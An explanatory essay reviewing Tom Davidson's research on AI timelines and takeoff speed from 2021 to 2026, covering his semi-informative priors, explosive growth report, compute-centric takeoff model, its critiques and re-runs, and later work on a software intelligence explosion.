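# Tom Davidson's views on AI timelines and takeoff speed, 2021 to 2026

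## What did Davidson's 2021 reports say about when AGI might arrive?

Tom Davidson forecasts when artificial intelligence will match human workers and how fast it will improve around that point. He is a senior research fellow at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. According to Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, he earned a master's degree in physics and philosophy at Oxford and previously worked at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the UK government's AI Security Institute and a startup. At Open Philanthropy he published two long reports in 2021, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* in March and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* in June.

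The first report is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson's 2021 definition also required that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work. A collection of narrower systems working together would count. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a level like this. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability, and one can expect a late AGI with a fast takeoff or the reverse. Davidson did not model takeoff speed until 2023.

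Forecasters usually divide the sources of AI progress into compute and software. Compute is the amount of computation that developers use to train models or run experiments, and it grows when they buy more chips or when chips get cheaper. Software covers everything else, including algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model. If better AI speeds up the work of improving AI, the resulting feedback loop can accelerate progress without any outside push. The March report doesn't include this loop. It estimates probabilities while deliberately setting aside much of what is known about AI.

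### Research as a series of trials

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, the usual starting point for the field. Once a year this person hears how many people worked on AI, how much compute they used, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what probability the person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. He chose 2036 so that readers could compare his answer with a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%.

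The obvious tool is Laplace's rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed a constant but unknown daily chance, initially treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and got a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AGI, each calendar year counts as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16 years.

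Davidson thinks this answer is too high because Laplace's rule starts from unreasonable odds. Before any evidence comes in, the rule puts the chance of success on the first trial at one half. That means a 50% chance of AGI within a year of the Dartmouth workshop and a 91% chance within ten years. Those odds are too high given how ambitious research projects usually go, and 64 years of failure do not fully correct the error. The rule's answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With two-year trials the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

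Davidson fixes this by letting the forecaster set the first-trial probability using whatever is known about comparable projects, which makes the prior "semi-informative". The forecaster can also adjust the date from which to count failures, the definition of a trial, and a number he calls "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

With one virtual success, his usual choice, the arithmetic is short. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(N + n). Take a first-trial probability of 1/300 and the 64 failed years to 2020:

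- The chance of success in the next year is 1/364, so the chance of failure is 363/364.
- If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 in the sixteenth year.
- Multiplied together, the sixteen fractions cancel down to 363/379.
- The chance of at least one success is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

The failure to develop AGI since 1956 has little effect on the estimate. It lowers the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, and without that change the 16-year probability would be about 5%. Davidson concludes more generally that "people have been trying for ages" is a weak argument against AGI arriving soon. To get a figure far below 5%, someone would have to have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take many hundreds of years.

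### Where the 1/300 comes from

Nearly everything now hangs on the first-trial probability. At 1/50 the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12%. At 1/1000 it is 1.5%.

Davidson draws on four groups of comparable cases. The one he trusts most is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he settles on a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. Inventions that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a ceiling of about 1/130. Applying the same reasoning to every grand technology now under development gives another ceiling of about 1/100, because a much higher number would predict an implausible number of technological revolutions each decade. The best data are on notable mathematical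 conjectures, which are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak". His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100, and he says a reasonable person could differ from his individual estimates by a factor of three or more.

The other inputs affect the estimate less, at least when each trial is a calendar year. For example, the count of failures could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Ancient years saw very little technological progress, so when Davidson weights each year by how much progress it contained, the whole period before 1956 counts as about 140 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3%. If every year counted equally, the thousands of extra failures would lower that chance to about 0.2%.

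### Counting effort instead of years

Treating each calendar year as one trial ignores the growth of the field, since far more people worked on AI in 2019 than in 1960. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. Using a percentage reflects a standard economic model of research, in which each doubling of cumulative effort raises the level of technology by the same proportion. It also suits a forecaster who does not know the required effort even to within a factor of ten.

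To set the odds for this kind of trial, he asks how fast a typical research field grows. American research effort as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers has grown by about 11% a year. AI therefore gets through trials roughly two and a half times as fast as the typical field for which 1/300 a year seemed right. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 years, but the next 16 years also count as about 40, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to about 8%.

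The third definition counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system as a trial. In 2020 the record was held by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and considered maximum spending of either $100 million or $100 billion. Those figures imply a training run with about two thousand or two million times as much compute as GPT-3's, so there would be many trials in those 16 years.

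Setting the odds per trial is harder here. One of Davidson's methods converts the researcher-year figure into compute and gives roughly 10% by 2036. Others use biological benchmarks, such as the computation a human brain performs by age 30, or the vastly larger amount that all nervous systems performed over evolution. These give between 12% and 22%, and his average across the methods is 15%. The highest results come from versions that count failures only from when AI systems first used about as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. AI passed that point so recently that there are hardly any failures to count. Davidson concedes that this part of the work strains his rule against using specific theories of how AGI might be built.

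To combine the three definitions, he gives each an initial weight, reserves some weight for AGI being impossible, and adjusts the weights using Bayes' theorem. A definition that implied AGI would probably exist by 2020 loses weight because AGI did not exist by then. The inputs and results for his low, central and high cases are as follows.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
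| Start of counting | 1956 | mostly 1956 | mostly later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson says he set the weights by intuition. The figures for 2100 also depend on crude assumptions about the decades after 2036, including that spending on the largest training run stops rising.

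Once the forecast allows for AGI being impossible, a more optimistic first-trial probability can lower the chance of AGI by 2036. With a 20% initial chance of impossibility, a very optimistic first-trial probability of 1/10 gives a 5.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while a more modest 1/100 gives 6.3%. At 1/10, 64 years of failure would be so unlikely if AGI were possible that impossibility becomes the best explanation. Davidson counts this as another reason to keep the first-trial probability low.

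### A prior, and not a personal forecast

Davidson's 8% excludes evidence about what AI systems could do, how quickly they were improving, how they compare with brains and what AI researchers expect, so it would be a mistake to read it as what he believed in 2021. The calculation includes GPT-3's compute but not its ability to write. The report contains no separate forecast that takes the excluded evidence into account. Davidson calls the 8% "all-things-considered", but he means only that he considered different ways of counting trials.

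Davidson did say how some of the evidence his method leaves out would change its estimates. He thought existing systems were so far from AGI that the method's probabilities for the next few years were too high. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers the central figure for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Expert surveys supported higher probabilities, as did a draft by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system and when developers could afford it. Her probabilities for the coming decades were slightly higher than his.

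Readers have sometimes confused the prior with Davidson's own belief. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later online argument, one participant recalled Cotra's work as giving a median of about 30 years and Davidson's as giving a significantly longer one. That is a fair description of the numbers, but it is very little evidence of what Davidson himself expected.

### What reviewers and readers objected to

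The most basic complaint is about the idea of a first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explained the method with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the prior "useless", arguing that a first trial is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, let alone one that affects every later trial.

Davidson had addressed part of this in the report itself. The size of a trial does not affect the forecast if one sets the odds per trial to match, for instance by fixing a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years and calculating the odds per trial from that. A month then gets smaller odds than a year. He also accepts that AGI could not really have appeared in 1957, because it needs many separate achievements, so he built versions in which several independent problems must all be solved. With the chance of success in the first century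 held fixed, a version with 100 such problems raises the 4.2% estimate to 6.9%, because probability shifts from the early years to the later ones.

That reply works only for someone who has no idea how many problems are left. In Davidson's own example, even with Laplace's generous starting odds, knowing that three independent problems were all still unsolved in 2020 would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%. The commenter is wrong that the choice of unit invalidates the method, but right that the 1/300 it starts from has little support, since that figure remains a judgment call.

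Davidson published three academic reviews alongside the report, with his responses. The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions up front, with papers that scatter them and make readers search for them. Another reviewer objected to giving the central estimate to a decimal place when the inputs were so vague. Davidson himself writes that precision beyond one significant figure is not meaningful.

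A third reviewer doubted that a single probability can represent this kind of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get 50%, but they call for different degrees of caution. The reviewer wanted a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and a decision rule that guards against the worst possible regret.

Davidson granted that averaging everything into one number suits only people who maximise expected value. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally credible views, one holds that AGI is near. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, less than the 1 from not investing. But the worst regret from investing is 1 and the worst regret from not investing is 2, so someone who wants to minimise regret invests. Davidson left out rules like this one because he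 wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and because comparing them would have meant modelling what people could do about AGI. He also agreed that the report probably missed considerations nobody had thought of. These concessions matter, but they concern how to use the 8% more than whether it is too high or too low.

### Could AI make the economy explode?

Davidson had set aside one more kind of evidence in March. Income per person in the United States has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years. If AGI would transform the economy, perhaps that steadiness is a reason to doubt that AGI is coming. The June report takes up this question, but it forecasts the rate of economic growth, so it does not give a second AGI timeline.

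Davidson asks whether explosive growth could occur by 2100. He defines it as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In a short companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years.

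The case for taking this seriously starts with the history of economic growth, which has been steady in the richest countries for 150 years but has sped up enormously over the past 10,000. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop. For most of that time, more output meant more food, which meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Doubling the workers and their tools roughly doubles what an economy makes. If the larger population also comes up with better techniques, output more than doubles, and the next round of growth starts from a higher base and goes faster.

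The loop then broke because people began to have fewer children as countries became rich, a change known as the demographic transition, and extra output stopped leading to extra workers. AI could restore the loop if machines can do people's work, including research. An economy could then spend its output on more machines, which would produce more ideas and more output, and the birth rate would no longer limit growth.

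Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain. One objection he considered was that new ideas get harder to find, which could slow the loop even with a huge supply of artificial researchers. Another was that a few tasks might resist automation. If every product still needs some step that only a person can perform, that step limits how fast the whole economy can grow, however cheap the other steps become.

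## What did his 2023 model say about the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff?

Davidson's June 2021 report was about what would happen to the economy once machines could do people's work. It left open how long the step from moderately useful AI to AGI would take, and how much AI would shorten that step by helping with its own development. In January 2023 he shared a draft model of both, along with a post about its main lessons, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The final version came out in June 2023.

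*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do 100%. The research group Epoch AI wrote the model's code and built a public website where people can try different inputs. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in a person's head. A plumber's cognitive tasks, for example, include working out what is wrong and choosing a repair. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counts a task as one AI "could do" if firms could profitably switch to AI with less than a year's work and there were enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Takeoff could therefore begin before many firms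 had adopted AI.

The 20% mark corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson admits the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% mark, a single success such as automated driving could count as the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

### How far apart are 20% and 100%?

The model expresses the difficulty of building an AI system as the effective compute needed to train it, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm gets the same result with half as many calculations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Effective compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, counted as if developers were still using 2020 algorithms.

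Davidson based his estimate of the training compute required for AGI on Cotra's report, known as Bio Anchors. His central value was 10³⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for a transformative system. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This approach assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that later software progress only reduces that amount.

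He then had to guess how much less compute would be enough to train AI that could do 20% of tasks. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two increases of that size might separate AI that could do 20% of tasks from AI that could do all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000).

Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10% bigger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, and if that trend continued, making a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points. Davidson thought this would be enough to go from doing a fifth of all tasks to doing all of them. A model ten times bigger needs perhaps 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.

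The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, but computers are far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so AI might do 20% of tasks long before it could do the hardest ones. On the other hand, the tasks within a job usually depend on each other so much that automating a few of them means reorganising everything. AI that could take over a fifth of the work without much reorganising might be nearly good enough to do all of it. Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark at 10³² FLOP, and thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

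### Dividing the gap by the speed

Developers can cross the gap in several ways at once:

effective compute of the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because these quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson expected them to grow faster after "wake-up", when investors and governments grasp how much AI could be worth. He placed this at the point where AI could do 6% of tasks. After wake-up in his model, software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years without help from AI. World spending on computation doubles about every three years, as does the amount of computation a dollar buys, at least at first. Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, up to a limit.

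If the gap is four orders of magnitude, raising the share of chips covers one of them. Progress through the other three runs at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts 3 ÷ 0.4, or roughly eight years. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, only one remains after the increase in share, and takeoff lasts two or three years, less than half as long.

The full model includes delays and bottlenecks that this sum leaves out, and they lengthen takeoff from eight years to about twelve. Davidson then lets AI do part of the work of improving AI, which shortens takeoff to about five years.

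If AI takes over half the tasks in chip design, for example, the engineers can put all their time into the other half, which alone doubles output. AI can also do far more of its own tasks than people did, but the extra work helps only up to a point because the human half becomes the bottleneck. With Davidson's guess about the strength of that bottleneck, total output rises to between 2 and 8 times its earlier level. More generally, if AI does a fraction *x* of the tasks, output is multiplied by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. That is 1.25 to about 2 times when AI does 20% of tasks, and 4 to 64 times when it does 75%, so most of the acceleration comes late.

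Davidson also expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole. He thought that by the time AI could do 20% of all tasks, it might be doing 40% of the tasks in AI research and making that research about 1.8 times as fast.

Finally, the model ran 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that Davidson chose.

| Method | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI | 8 years |
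| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs | 3 years |

The median is shorter than five years partly because the random runs exclude cases that combine a wide gap with a low requirement for AGI. In those cases, AI would already be doing a noticeable share of the world's work. Excluding them lowers the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Another reason is that the runs allow for AI research being especially easy to automate.

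Software and chips contribute about equally to the acceleration. The median doubling times, in years, fall as follows.

| | 10 years before full automation | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Davidson pointed out that the model's doubling times for world output are probably too short, because it has no delay between developing an AI system and deploying it. Spending matters most when takeoff is very short, because crossing the whole gap in under a year would require developers to move a much larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson estimated that help from AI brought AGI forward by about six years compared with Bio Anchors, and that faster growth in training budgets brought it forward by about two.

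### Why an easier AGI would come both sooner and faster

If AGI needs less effective compute, developers will reach it earlier, and takeoff will probably be shorter too. AI in 2023 could automate far less than 20% of tasks, so the compute gap between the 20% mark and AGI must be smaller than the gap between 2023's AI and AGI, which shrinks as the requirement falls. Developers would also reach the 20% mark while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could increase training compute rapidly by using more of them. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

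The relationship reverses if the requirement for AGI stays fixed and only the gap changes. A wider gap makes takeoff longer, but AI that can help researchers also arrives earlier, which speeds up their progress and brings AGI forward. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three.

### The model's dates and Davidson's own beliefs

Across the 10,000 runs, the median year for AI that could do every cognitive task was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors. One run in five reached that point by late 2032, and one in five had not reached it by 2070. The 20% chance by late 2032 is much higher than the 8% chance by 2036 in Davidson's 2021 prior, which left out most of the relevant evidence.

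A single run of the model using Davidson's best guess for every input gave 2044 as the date of AGI. That date moves about five years earlier, close to the often-quoted 2040, if developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power to run the finished model. Davidson took this possibility seriously because OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger. He also estimated that anyone able to train AGI would have enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it.

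Davidson was less precise about his own timeline. In the January post he thought AGI was unlikely by 2030 and that developers probably could not train it by about 2035. The research had raised his probability of AGI by 2060, because a later arrival would mean that AI was not even good enough by 2040 to speed up its own development substantially. These remarks are consistent with a median of 2043, but they do not show that this was his own median.

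He did give his own probabilities for takeoff speed, assuming AGI arrives this century. In January he put about 10% on a takeoff of less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. The June report has almost the same distribution, shown here next to the model's.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Model | Davidson, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
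| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

He widened the range using his own judgment. A sudden jump in ability could take AI across even a large gap, and he gave about a 6% probability to a jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress somewhere around human level. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because collecting data, deploying AI in research and finding new roles for people would all take time. He did not adjust for the possibility that governments or companies would deliberately slow down.

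All of this is about what AI could do. If AGI turned out to be safe, Davidson expected AI to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. He expected caution, regulation and resistance from the workers it would replace to slow adoption.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), suspected that people who build models like this adjust the inputs until the date matches what those around them already expect. He noted that Cotra had moved her date to 2040, partly because she had read Davidson's work. Davidson had added a reason to expect AGI sooner and still ended up with a later date than hers. Alexander was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no accepted answer for it to match. But by June 2023 he thought the model's wake-up date of roughly 2034 already looked far too late.

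### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people at almost every cognitive task) to be even faster, taking less than a year unless people chose to slow down. The version of the report that Alexander quoted gave a range of 1 to 12 months, but the final version dropped the lower limit.

The argument depends mainly on how many copies of an AGI its developers could run. Davidson supposed that 20,000 good researchers were doubling software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. A company that had just trained AGI might be able to run 100 million copies. Even if progress had become 100 times harder by then, so that one doubling took 4 million researcher-years, the copies could finish it within about a month if they could divide the work well. Slow experiments or long training runs could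 slow them down, but Davidson still expected superintelligence within a year.

He supported this estimate by noting that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. He had used a slower rate for the model's dates, one doubling every 2.5 years, because most measurements came from narrow areas of AI and he wanted to be cautious. A faster rate would have brought AGI forward by two to five years, so his headline dates are later than they would have been if he had used the one-year doubling time for them too.

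### Problems in the code and in the conclusions

A critic on the EA Forum found an odd result by changing two inputs together. The critic raised the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widened the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, which kept the 20% mark at 10³². This makes the hardest tasks harder, with no obvious reason for the easy ones to change, yet wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier.

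This happens because the code divides the gap into seven equal steps and uses steps of the same size to place the tasks below 20%. The 5% mark, for example, sits two and a half steps below the 20% mark. Widening the gap makes every step longer, so the requirement for doing 5% of tasks falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. As a result, a change that should only have affected the hardest work also makes investors wake up sooner.

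Davidson, who commented on the critique before its publication, suggested that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched together below it too. This is a reasonable default, but he thought the stretch from 1% to 20% was at least about as large as the stretch from 20% to 100%, and the code makes it at most half as large. In the example above, fixing the easy tasks in place has a modest effect, lengthening takeoff from about 8.6 years to 11.

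The critic's objection to the claim that a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI is more serious. The claim holds when someone widens the gap and leaves every other input alone, but whatever makes takeoff slow in reality could easily change other inputs too. If the hard tasks are so hard to automate that human researchers become a worse bottleneck, and extra thinking time no longer makes up for a smaller training run, the model produces a slower takeoff and a later AGI. Davidson's result is a property of his equations, and it would take a separate argument to show that the world works the same way.

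The same applies to his claim that takeoff could last more than ten years only if AGI were extremely hard to develop. He based this partly on trying different inputs, which usually produced such a slow takeoff only when AGI required at least 10³⁸ FLOP. But the model has no input for data. If a shortage of good training data held up the later tasks, takeoff could be slow even though AGI needed relatively little compute. Davidson listed data among the model's omissions and said that including it could lengthen or shorten takeoff.

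In December 2023 Trent Kannegieter published a review with five independent arguments for later dates. He had first presented it to Davidson, who encouraged him to make it public. Epoch AI's later measurements of how fast developers were scaling up supported earlier dates.

### The re-run that moved full automation to about 2030

In early 2025 another forecaster reran the model with newer data. Epoch AI had found that the effective compute of the largest training runs was growing about 12-fold each year, while the original settings implied about 2.5-fold. This change alone moved the model's predicted date for full automation from around 2040 to late 2034.

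The forecaster also lowered the requirement for AGI. They estimated that AI systems from late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Following Davidson's curve up from that point gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP for AGI, several thousand times lower than his 10³⁶. This change alone moved the original date to 2032. Combined with the faster growth, it moved the date to late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and for other views about current AI, the forecaster gave a range from 2026 to 2035 with a mean of 2030.

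The faster growth is based on measurements, but the 2.5% was a judgment based on a few tests and a survey of researchers. The forecaster considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. Davidson discussed the update at length with the forecaster and offered suggestions, but that does not amount to endorsing 2030 as his own date.

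## Why did he come to think AI progress could accelerate without more chips?

In Davidson's 2023 model, better AI sped up software research and chip design together, and developers kept buying more chips. He had also raised the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which better software would accelerate progress even if the number of chips stayed the same. In a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress in the previous five years. He thought software progress might become ten times faster once AI could do all AI research, though diminishing returns or other bottlenecks might prevent this.

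Chips are slow to make and fairly easy to track. A company could improve its software on machines it already owned, and governments that watched only the supply of chips might miss it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the full argument that this could lead to very rapid progress. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress that accelerates because AI is improving its own software on a fixed amount of hardware.

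### From automated research to a feedback loop

Eth and Davidson start from AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They call it ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. As in Davidson's 2023 argument about superintelligence, the developer could run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson expected the copies together to do as much thinking as millions of excellent researchers.

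The first versions might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. But versions that needed less computing power would soon follow, because the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months. Eth and Davidson guessed that with so many extra researchers, it might double every month or two.

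Whether progress then accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement gives the company more or better AI researchers, but the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A single researcher writes two papers in two months, which doubles the software's efficiency and lets the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so something would have to interrupt the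 process before then.

The number r describes the balance between the two effects. It is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. A gain in ability counts as a doubling of software if it is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers.

The effect of r on speed follows from this definition. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of total effort, so the work needed for each doubling is 2^(1/r) times the work needed for the last. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days, the next few take:

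| r | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

When r is below 1, progress slows down but can still be fast for a while. At 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. When r is above 1, progress accelerates until software gets close enough to its physical limits to bring r down. These figures assume that ten researchers achieve as much in a month as one does in ten months. In practice they would get in each other's way, which would bring all the rows closer to the steady one.

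### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. The best data are on image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

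Eth and Davidson thought these other areas less relevant to leading AI systems. They also thought the figures left out gains in ability and techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, each of which might as much as double r. Their best guess was that r was between 1 and 4. By comparison, Davidson had earlier estimated an r of 5 to 7 for computing hardware.

In August 2025, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden made a more careful estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it for the ways a software intelligence explosion would differ from the past.

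| Step | Median r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI smarter | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other techniques add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is for smarter AI. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model for the same money, and a smarter researcher may be worth more than two ordinary ones. Davidson and Houlden treated this gain as equal to 2 doublings in the number of AI copies, between the roughly 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

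The two adjustments for compute lower the estimate instead. Human researchers made their past discoveries while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, so some of that progress came from the additional chips. The larger adjustment, from 3 to 1.7, reflects a difference between two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months.

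The final range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of the median to three times the median. Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. They therefore estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially, after the first jump in speed.

The median is so close to 1 that small changes in the assumptions matter. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7 for smarter AI instead of 2, the median would have been almost exactly 1. The acceleration at 1.2 is also gentle. Each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last once their model accounts for researchers getting in each other's way and for the role of compute.

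### Could AI researchers run out of compute?

Davidson considered a shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Machine learning researchers need chips to run experiments, so past a certain point, adding researchers might not speed up progress because they would be waiting for the same chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that Davidson published in April, examines a precise version of this objection. It borrows a formula that economists use to describe how workers and machines combine to produce output. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of software progress is:

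pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, a fixed amount of compute limits how much extra labour can speed up progress. Suppose compute stays at 1, its present level, and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows without limit, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could therefore speed up progress only about 30-fold. Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which lowers the limit to about 6-fold.

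Davidson had several reasons to think that ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in a factory:

- Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of workers to machines varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- Measurements over longer periods tend to give values closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways to use plentiful labour. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in days or weeks.
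- The economic data are about more workers, and say nothing about smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.
- More efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so a company could run more of them on the same chips.
- AI could also improve through routes that need few large experiments, such as better tools around an existing model.

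He gave particular weight to how low the ceilings on speed were. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early, he found a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and one below 30x fairly implausible. His best guess for ρ was therefore between −0.2 and 0. This estimate relies on his judgment about a situation nobody has seen, and he acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

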